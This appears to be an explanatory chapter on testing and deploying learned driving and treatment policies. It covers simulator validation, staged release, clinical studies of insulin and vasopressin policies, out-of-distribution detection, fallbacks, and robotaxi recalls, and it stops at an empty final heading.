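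AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, runs driving models in reconstructions of recorded scenes. The release included about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours of driving in total. Like RAD, AlpaSim keeps the car near the recorded path, within 4 metres on either side, according to *Argus* (2026). *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that in one track of AlpaSim's 2026 competition, the other road users replay their recorded movements. NVIDIA has since announced a learned traffic model that reacts to the car, in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Five hours of scenes can help developers compare models and find common faults, but that is too little driving to estimate how often rare crashes happen.

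### Testing the simulator itself

The most direct check is to reproduce real drives in the simulator and compare the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, did this for 138 real drives through intersections, and ran 781 further drives in simulation only. They compared measures such as the car's smallest distance from another vehicle. If $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results, $n$ the number of pairs and $k$ the number of extra simulated drives, adding the simulations cuts the variance of the estimated average by a share of:

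$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.995, the formula gives 84%, close to the 83% Luo and colleagues measured. With simulation, the 138 real drives were as informative as 807 without it. For a walking robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, the simulator was almost no help. Luo and colleagues note that the method applies to average performance, not rare failures. A simulator could reproduce 138 uneventful drives almost perfectly and still simulate crashes inaccurately.

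Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, also recreates real scenarios in simulation and compares the truck's simulated and real paths. It reports a realism score of 99.7%. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, told Transport Topics that this was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details (*Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*).

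Simulated sensor data need a separate check. AETHER's images looked much more realistic than those of earlier simulators, but one driving model still scored 0.265 for object detection on them, compared with 0.380 on real images. Li and colleagues mark each moment as trusted only if the car is close to the recorded path and heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault crashes happened at trusted moments, and Li and colleagues attribute these crashes to the driving model. That conclusion is too strong, because their test of trust compares simulated images with other simulated images and doesn't measure how much worse the model performs on them than on real ones.

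Simulated traffic should match how people drive and how they crash. Liu and colleagues let simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted how often they did so to match crash records. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to crash data. As in the merging example, it also provides little evidence about reactions to a policy that drives unlike a human.

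### Whether generated worlds can serve as tests

A world produced by a generative model is harder to check, because there may be no recording to compare it with. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested two such driving worlds. The one with the more realistic video followed the car's commands less accurately. They propose five levels of evidence:

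1. The video looks realistic.
2. Different actions lead to suitably different results.
3. The developer states the conditions and length of drive for which the simulator is valid, and the simulator rejects anything else.
4. Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's.
5. Results in the simulator predict results on the road.

Only at the fifth level would they accept a simulated result as safety evidence.

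Safety researcher Philip Koopman objects in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* that "You have AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former federal safety adviser, calls using simulated data both to build and to validate simulated worlds "the ultimate in hubris" and expects it to cause deaths. Waymo responds that it has had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Waabi cites its realism score, and its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, says developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it.

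Waymo's record is good evidence that its whole development process works, but it does not show that the generated worlds are accurate, because road tests may have caught the simulator's mistakes. Waymo could answer Koopman more directly by publishing a comparison of real and simulated drives, including near misses.

### Dangers missing from the scenario model

As with reweighted records, importance weights cannot account for an event that the scenario model leaves out. In the cut-in example, suppose the model contains no objects falling from lorries, but on real roads one falls in one encounter in 2 million, and the policy crashes half the time. These crashes would more than double the true crash rate, from one in 5 million encounters to one in 2.2 million. Running more simulations would not reveal them, and would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

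A developer who thinks of the hazard can add it to the test, but has to give it a realistic probability. If $P(x)$ stays at zero, so does the weight, and crashes involving the hazard add nothing to the estimated crash rate. A poor guess also distorts the estimate. If the developer assumes that blind-spot cut-ins happen once in a million encounters but they actually happen once in 100,000, the estimated rate of crashes from them is ten times too low. Developers can look for missing hazards in crash reports and near misses, but some will appear only when the policy drives on real roads.

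## Introducing a policy to patients and public roads in stages

Because some hazards appear only in real use, developers release a policy in stages. At each stage, the policy gets more control or reaches more people, but only if the results so far are good enough. In medicine, the usual order is:

| Stage | People at risk | What it can reveal | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation on another hospital's records | Nobody, apart from loss of privacy | Worse results with other patients and habits of care | The policy loses its lead over clinicians, or few records match its choices |
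| Silent running, with advice hidden from staff | Nobody | Missing or late data, impossible doses, frequent disagreement | Clinicians judge some of the hidden advice dangerous |
| Advice to clinicians | Patients whose clinician accepts bad advice | How staff use the advice | Harm after accepted advice, or staff who stop checking it |
| Randomised trial | Patients assigned to the policy | Whether patients do better than under usual care | Harm passes a preset limit |
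| Limited autonomy | Patients treated without a prior check | What follows from errors that nobody corrects | Harm that the dose limits should have prevented |

Driving has a similar sequence:

| Stage | People at risk | What it can reveal | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed course | Test staff | Faults in braking, steering and planned emergencies | The car fails a planned manoeuvre |
| Public roads with a safety driver | The driver and other road users | Errors in ordinary traffic | The driver still often has to prevent crashes |
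| Driverless, without passengers | Other road users | What follows from errors that nobody interrupts | An avoidable crash, or cars that block traffic |
| Restricted service | Passengers as well | Problems at pick-ups, and crash rates in a small area | More crashes than human drivers have there |
| Expansion | People in new places | Effects of local roads, weather and habits | Worse results than in the original area |

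A hospital can test the policy by assigning patients at random to it or to usual care, but a taxi company has no such control group and must compare its cars with records of human driving.

A team should set numerical criteria for stopping before each stage begins, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. For example, a hospital could halt an insulin policy if more than two of the first 50 patients have a glucose reading below 54 mg/dl. This rule would have an 89% chance of stopping a policy that causes such readings in 10% of patients, and an 8% chance of mistakenly stopping one that causes them in 2%.

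### External validation and the vasopressin study

External validation tests a policy on records from places that supplied none of its training data. A policy can pass and still lose much of its advantage. Desman and colleagues report that GLUCOSE's average dosing error in internal testing was 0.9 units, against 1.97 for clinicians. In the external data the errors were 1.90 and 2.24 units, so the policy's advantage fell from about 1.1 units to 0.3.

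One of the largest external validations of a learned treatment policy concerns septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise the pressure and may then add vasopressin, but they have little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

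The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ-failure score and lactate, a blood chemical that rises in shock. In the external data, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in far more patients than clinicians did, and earlier in their illness.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
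| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a baseline mortality of 40%, about the average in the external data, this odds ratio corresponds to a mortality of 35%.

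This association doesn't prove that the rule saves lives, because nobody assigned patients to be treated according to it. The records lacked the source of the infection and how quickly doctors dealt with it. A team that drains an abscess promptly may also start vasopressin early, and the benefit of the drainage would then appear to come from the drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention. They calculate that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were associated with both death and care that matched the rule by a factor of about 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. In Rhee's stroke study, a gain mostly disappeared even though an unrecorded variable would have needed an 18-fold association to explain it.

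They also ran two checks that should have found no effect, such as whether matching care predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one. Neither found a significant association, but this is only mildly reassuring because both intervals were wide enough to include an association as strong as the main result but in the opposite direction.

The result also depended on how the researchers built the model. It was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11.

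The records contain few direct examples of the rule in use. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour. An hour also counted as a match if the rule did not recommend starting the drug and clinicians did not start it, so the odds ratio does not simply compare early with late vasopressin.

The learned rule did better than three simple ones, but these were weak comparisons. One started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7, almost twice the median dose at which clinicians started it. Another delayed it by at least 12 hours. A fairer test would have included a simple rule that starts vasopressin early, such as at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2.

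Earlier randomised trials are another reason for caution. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, vasopressin did not significantly reduce deaths in those trials and did little to improve kidney problems. Yet in the study, patients whose care matched the policy's recommendations had less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). Better timing of vasopressin might explain why this result differs from the trials, but an effect this large could also come from confounding.

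Two randomised trials address part of the question. One is VASSPR, described by the University of Aberdeen, in which whole groups of patients switch between a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. It began in 2024, before the learned rule was published. A registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists an enrolment of 2,050, a lower threshold of 0.1 and a primary completion date of July 2026. The other trial, listed in Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, has 300 patients and prompts doctors to start vasopressin at either a lower or a higher norepinephrine dose.

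Neither trial tests the learned rule. Good results would support earlier vasopressin, but a hospital could then adopt a fixed threshold, which is much easier to check than a policy that changes with the patient's condition. To justify the policy, a trial would have to compare it with the best fixed threshold.

### The first prospective studies in patients

Frost and colleagues' review of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare included three studies that tested their policies prospectively in people, with 36 patients in total. The review's scope excludes some medical uses of reinforcement learning, such as a 2024 trial called REINFORCE, which used it to personalise messages about taking medication.

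Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, moved their insulin policy towards patients in small steps:

1. They gave 40 patients' records to the policy and to 15 doctors, and compared the doses with those of an expert panel. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
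2. They used records from another hospital. Experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.
3. They connected the policy to a hospital's computer system, and specialists reviewed its live advice for 20 patients. The doctors adopted 77.5% of its plans in the second round of reviews, more than in the first.
4. They ran a five-day trial with 16 hospital patients. A doctor confirmed the insulin plan twice a day and could reject it.

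The early steps measured agreement with experts, which shows that a policy is reasonable but not that it improves patients' health. In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dl, and time in the target range rose from 61% on the first day to 86% on the last. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients the true rate could be as high as 17%. The trial had no control group, and patients who get standard meals and frequent dose adjustments on a diabetes ward would probably have improved under their doctors' care alone.

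In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a policy more freedom, but for a much shorter time. Four patients had implants that send electrical pulses into the brain to reduce symptoms such as tremor. Standard devices keep the pulses at a constant strength, while the policy adjusted the strength every two seconds. No doctor could approve each change, so the researchers capped the strength at the level the patient's clinicians had chosen, limited each session to 5 to 20 minutes, and had specialists supervise.

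This study also used exploration in patients, which is hard to justify with insulin, as discussed earlier. In the early sessions, a controller chose strengths at random, but only above a safety minimum. A strength slightly too low for a few minutes is uncomfortable but easy to reverse, unlike a large overdose of insulin.

The researchers placed a session of standard stimulation between any two sessions with a learned policy, so each patient served as their own comparison. The policies used 20% to 55% less energy than standard stimulation, and most symptom measures did not differ significantly between the two. The study included only four patients and about 15 hours of testing under learned policies, so it is weak evidence that the treatments work equally well.

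The third policy adjusted exercise, drinking and toilet schedules for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 patients for three months, without a control group. Clinicians reviewed the system's advice when its confidence was low or the case was complex, and fixed limits prevented abrupt changes.

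The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. But 11 of the men were within three months of surgery, when many would be recovering anyway. And the reward measured whether patients kept to the programme, not whether they leaked less. Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory.

Stronger evidence would come from larger trials with control groups, such as the one reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior specialists. The paper does not describe the system as reinforcement learning. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points.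 It stayed above −6, the threshold the researchers had set beforehand for counting the system as no worse than the specialists.

This result covers five days on specialised diabetes wards, so it provides little evidence about intensive care or treatment at home. It also cannot replace a trial of a reinforcement learning policy. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of computation.

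### How supervision creates a shift of its own

Silent running has the same weakness as an open-loop driving test. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dl, the hidden policy recommends 4 units of insulin, and the nurse gives 2. The next reading is 180, and the policy bases its next recommendation on that. If the patient had received 4 units, the reading might have been 90. A month of silent running could therefore pass without testing the policy on any of the low readings that its own doses would cause.

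Silent running is still a good test of the data supply. It can show that laboratory results arrive an hour later than they appeared to in the training records, or that a new glucose meter reports in different units.

Once clinicians see the advice, they selectively reject some of it. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 would cause harm. Clinicians catch 40 of these and also reject 60 good ones, so they adopt 90% of the advice, close to the figure in the trial by Wang and colleagues. Only 10 of the 900 adopted recommendations, or 1.1%, cause harm. If a hospital removed the check because these supervised results were good, the rate of harm would more than quadruple, to 5%.

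In fact the increase could be larger, because clinicians' corrections also stop the policy's errors from compounding.

The opposite problem arises if clinicians stop checking the policy's recommendations. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The rate could be this high because the advice was very good or because the doctors had come to trust it without much thought. A hospital can find out which explanation is right by having a separate panel review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

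Selective rejection also affects retraining. The records contain no outcomes for the 40 harmful recommendations that clinicians caught, so a new version of the policy may still rate those doses highly. The hospital should record the recommended dose, the dose the patient received and the reason for any difference. Its trial analysis should compare all patients assigned to the policy with all those assigned to usual care. This comparison measures the combined effect of the policy and clinician review, so it is appropriate only if clinicians will keep reviewing the recommendations.

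Safety drivers have a similar effect. They brake before an error becomes a crash, and they stop smaller problems from growing. If a car hesitates at a junction, a safety driver may take over after a few seconds and drive on. Without a safety driver, the car could block the junction while other drivers try to squeeze past, a situation that never arose in supervised tests.

Waymo argues that driverless miles expose new situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". The argument is sound, but Waymo does not report how many faults it first found at this stage, so outsiders cannot tell how much supervised testing misses. The argument also does not justify skipping earlier stages, and Waymo itself tests on closed courses first. Its cars also carry a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike a safety driver, this system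 stays in the car after release, so tests that include it match later use.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

The best evidence from the later driving stages comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash records from the same cities. They found that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo has since reported the tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes mentioned earlier.

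Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims, which depend more on who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and two injury claims instead of about 26. The reductions were almost as large compared with drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment does not explain them. The human data came from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which makes the study more independent than Waymo's own reports, but Waymo employees co-wrote it.

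These comparisons depend on how complete the human records are. A taxi company has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. Suppose human drivers have three recorded injury crashes per million miles and the taxis have 0.8, a reduction of 73%. If a quarter of human injury crashes go unreported, the true human rate is four and the reduction is 80%. Researchers have to estimate the unreported share, and the estimate is less certain for minor crashes than for serious ones.

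Differences in exposure also affect the comparison with human drivers. A company chooses its taxis' streets and can suspend service in a storm, while people still have to drive home. Analysts can match the mix of streets, but matching weather and time of day is harder. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It is a fair benchmark for whether the taxis make a city safer, but not for whether a taxi drives better than a sober, attentive person.

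None of these problems seems large enough to explain a reduction of 80% or 90%, especially since crash records and insurance claims agree. The evidence that this service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong, but it does not extend to other companies' cars.

### Approving a policy that will change

Developers keep updating a policy after release, and repeating every stage for each update would take years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The developer submits a plan with the original application, and it has three parts:

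1. A description of the changes the developer expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, with the results it must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need one.

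For an insulin policy like GLUCOSE, a plan could allow the developer to retrain the policy every six months on new records, with the same inputs and the same maximum of 10 units an hour. The protocol could require the new version to do at least as well as the old one on patients from every participating hospital whose records were held back from training. Extending the policy to the third day after surgery, when patients eat normal meals, would probably fall outside the plan because those patients are in a different condition.

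The test is the weak point because, for a treatment policy, a comparison on held-back records is an off-policy estimate, with all the problems described earlier. A careful plan would also require silent running and then supervised use at one hospital before the update reached the others. It should specify who can restore the old version and how quickly.

In the United States, approval for self-driving cars depends largely on where and how they operate. The federal government does not approve vehicles before sale, although it can order recalls. One California agency issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, driverless tests and public deployment, and another decides whether a company may carry passengers. A company with a deployment permit needs further approval to operate in new areas or conditions. Other states have their own rules, so requirements for the same car can differ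 between states.

A permit tied to an area controls expansion well but software changes less well, because an update can change a car's behaviour on every street it already serves. Much of the protection then depends on the company's own release process. A company can first release an update to a small share of its fleet, but this will catch only common faults. If a fleet drives five million miles a week and 5% of it runs the new version, those cars cover 250,000 miles in that week. A fault that causes an average of one crash per million miles would have a 78% chance of causing none in that time.

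## Recognising unfamiliar conditions, falling back, and repairing failures after release

Some faults will get through every stage of release, and hospitals and roads keep changing afterwards. A deployed system therefore has to detect when its policy may be unreliable and have a safer fallback. Its developers then have to repair the fault without creating a new one.

### Signs that a policy is outside its experience

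A simple detector measures how far the current state is from the training data. It should not treat each measurement separately, because two ordinary values can make an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ allows for this:

$$d^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of current measurements, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose glucose and insulin rate have a correlation of 0.8 in the records, because clinicians give more insulin when glucose is high. If a patient's glucose and insulin rate are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d$ is 1.6. If glucose is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the insulin rate is 1.5 below, $d$ is 4.7. If the data follow a bell curve, 29% of training records would have a $d$ at least as large as the first patient's, but only one in 77,000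 would have a $d$ as large as the second's.

For camera images, developers usually measure distance using a neural network's internal summary of the image rather than its pixels. This summary may leave out what is new in the image.

Disagreement among models trained on the same records is another sign of unfamiliar conditions. In the earlier example, five models disagreed little about 4 units of insulin but widely about 9. A system that refers a dose to a clinician when the models disagree by more than 10 mg/dl would therefore allow 4 units and refer 9. But neither distance nor disagreement would reveal the earlier problem of a second hospital whose patients respond differently to the same dose.

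Prediction error, the gap between what a model predicted and what happened, can reveal this kind of change. If braking should slow a car at 4 metres per second squared but slows it at only 2, the road is probably slippery, even if it looks normal on camera. A car gets this information within a fraction of a second, but an insulin policy may have to wait an hour, and by then the patient has already received the dose.

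One surprising result may be chance, so gradual drift calls for a test that adds up evidence over many cases. The cumulative sum test, which comes from factory quality control, keeps a running score:

$$S_n=\max\Big(0,\ S_{n-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\Big)$$

Each result $x_n$ adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ to a score, where $p_0$ is the probability of that result under the old conditions and $p_1$ is its probability under the change the developer fears. Suppose a hospital wants to know if the risk of hypoglycaemia after 4 units of insulin has risen from 10% to 30%. Each patient with hypoglycaemia adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the score, and each patient without it subtracts 0.25. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 6.9, false alarms will be at least 1,000 patients apart on average.

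If the risk has tripled, the score rises by about 0.15 per patient and the alarm sounds after about 45 patients. Around 14 of them will have had hypoglycaemia, compared with 4 or 5 at the old rate. A rise to only 15% would be much harder to detect with these settings, because the score would still tend to fall.

### False alarms at ten checks a second

A car's detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The last column assumes a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day.

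| False alarms per check | Per car, per hour | Whole fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 360 | 14.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 144,000 |
| 1 in 36 million | 0.001 | 40 |

A developer could require five alarms in a row before the car reacts. If the false alarm rate were 1 in 100 and the checks were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur about once in 280,000 hours. But successive checks cover almost the same scene, so an odd shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. At the same 1 in 100 rate, if each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check, a car would have about 24 runs of five or more false alarms an hour. The rule also delays the response to a genuine alarm by 0.4 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres.

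Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar condition once in 100 hours, and its detector catches every one but gives a false alarm every ten hours. Ten of every 11 alarms are then false, and the people who answer them will come to expect false alarms.

False alarms are much less of a problem for a policy that acts once an hour. On a ward with 20 patients, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 decisions means about five unnecessary calls a day, which is a nuisance but probably tolerable for a hospital.

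### Independent checks on each action

A system can also check each proposed action against fixed limits, whether or not the situation seems unfamiliar. In Waymo's cars, for example, a separate onboard validation layer checks every planned path. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, using techniques such as reinforcement learning alongside the fixed limits.

Parts of the check may therefore also fail in unfamiliar scenes. The layer can enforce a lane closure only if it has the information that the lane is closed, so an illegal path will pass if the whole system misreads a row of cones. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, so the layer evidently does not stop every such path.

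A dose limit for insulin can be much simpler. In this version, the largest permitted dose is:

$$u_{\max}=\min\left(10,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{G-G_{\text{floor}}}{k}-u_{\text{active}}\right)\right)$$

Here $G$ is the glucose reading, $G_{\text{floor}}$ is the lowest level the hospital will aim for, $k$ is the expected fall in glucose per unit, and $u_{\text{active}}$ is the insulin still working from earlier doses. With a reading of 200 mg/dl, a floor of 110, a fall of 15 per unit and 3 units still active, the limit is (200 − 110)/15 − 3 = 3 units, so the patient gets 3 units if the policy proposes 4.

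This limit works no matter how wrong the policy's value estimates are, and hospital staff can check the arithmetic by hand. But $k$ is an assumption about the patient. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 25, the 3 permitted units and the 3 active ones will bring it down to 50, which is dangerously low. A faulty glucose sensor would feed wrong readings to both the limit and the policy. The limit also does not protect a patient who receives too little insulin.

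### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car can usually fall back on slowing down and stopping, but a stopped car can block an ambulance, and another driver may run into it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests delayed the answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

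Remote help is easy to overload because a company sizes it for problems that arise one at a time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once in five hours, and 20 workers can each answer 120 requests an hour. The cars make 200 requests an hour and the workers can handle 2,400. If a power cut makes each moving car ask three times an hour, the backlog grows until about 200 cars are standing at junctions at any moment, each for about five minutes. (Waymo has not published the real figures.)

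Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Some of the stopped cars blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately. Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

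Waymo responded with an update that lets its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for human checks should reduce jams, but the cars will also cross some junctions without the check they would previously have waited for.

The human check can itself be wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The preliminary report by federal accident investigators, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), adds that five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hit, but the car would have done better to stay stopped.

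Stopping treatment can harm a patient, so a hospital has no fallback equivalent to parking a car. Someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, and suddenly stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can be fatal within minutes. Repeating the last dose is safe only briefly, because the patient's condition may be changing for the same reason that set off the alarm. The usual fallback would be to follow a simple written protocol while the system calls a clinician.

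That clinician may be out of practice. Suppose a nurse used to set 20 insulin doses a shift, and a policy now sets 99% of them. The nurse now sets one dose every five shifts, typically for an unusual patient. Hospitals could have staff set doses by hand on some days and rehearse sudden handovers. The alarm should also show the recent doses, the readings and the reason for the handover, so that the clinician does not have to reconstruct them.

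### Recall filings as cases

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it has already fixed the fault with a software update. Four reports from 2025 and 2026 describe driverless cars that handled particular conditions badly. All four leave the cause field blank. Neither these reports nor the news accounts of two further recalls in November 2026 attribute the faults to reinforcement learning or distribution shift. The cases are therefore evidence about how fleets fail and how well repairs hold up, not about any one training method.

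**School buses.** According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had not caused this problem until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way.

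Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. There was no interim limit on driving near schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

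The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. This does not prove that the original fault survived, because in the January case in Austin a different fault led to the same violation. The car stayed stopped until it got the wrong answer. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

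On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected the water and slowed down but kept going. A better detector alone would not have helped, because the car's response was wrong. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that April storms swept away an empty Waymo in the city, apparently the same car.

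The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. That month another car got stranded in Atlanta after heavy rain. Waymo later improved its flood detection and resumed service in San Antonio in September. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Those may have been slower streets, which the recall did not cover.

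NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers a recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene with no cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from fires and updated the software on all 105 vehicles on 15 July. It knew of no other such event. Zoox filed the report the day after the update, too early to show whether the repair worked.

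One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The article doesn't mention any interim limit or recurrence.

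### Freeway closures and California's ban

Waymo's other recall that month was its second of the year over closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events from April to June. The count of autumn events comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the filing for recall 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
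|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, in six events |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its 3,871 affected cars; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
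| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo stops driverless freeway trips in every city |

In May, some cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow cars down when they might be among roadworks. It also gave remote workers more ways to help. These changes did not prevent the autumn events. The second recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, and for now the only remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events.

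Two incidents led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's motor vehicle department called driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

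Waymo must show that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency scenes before they can return to California's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It is still testing with a specialist in the car. The ban is compatible with Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles reveals little about repeated errors in one uncommon situation.

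### What a repair changes

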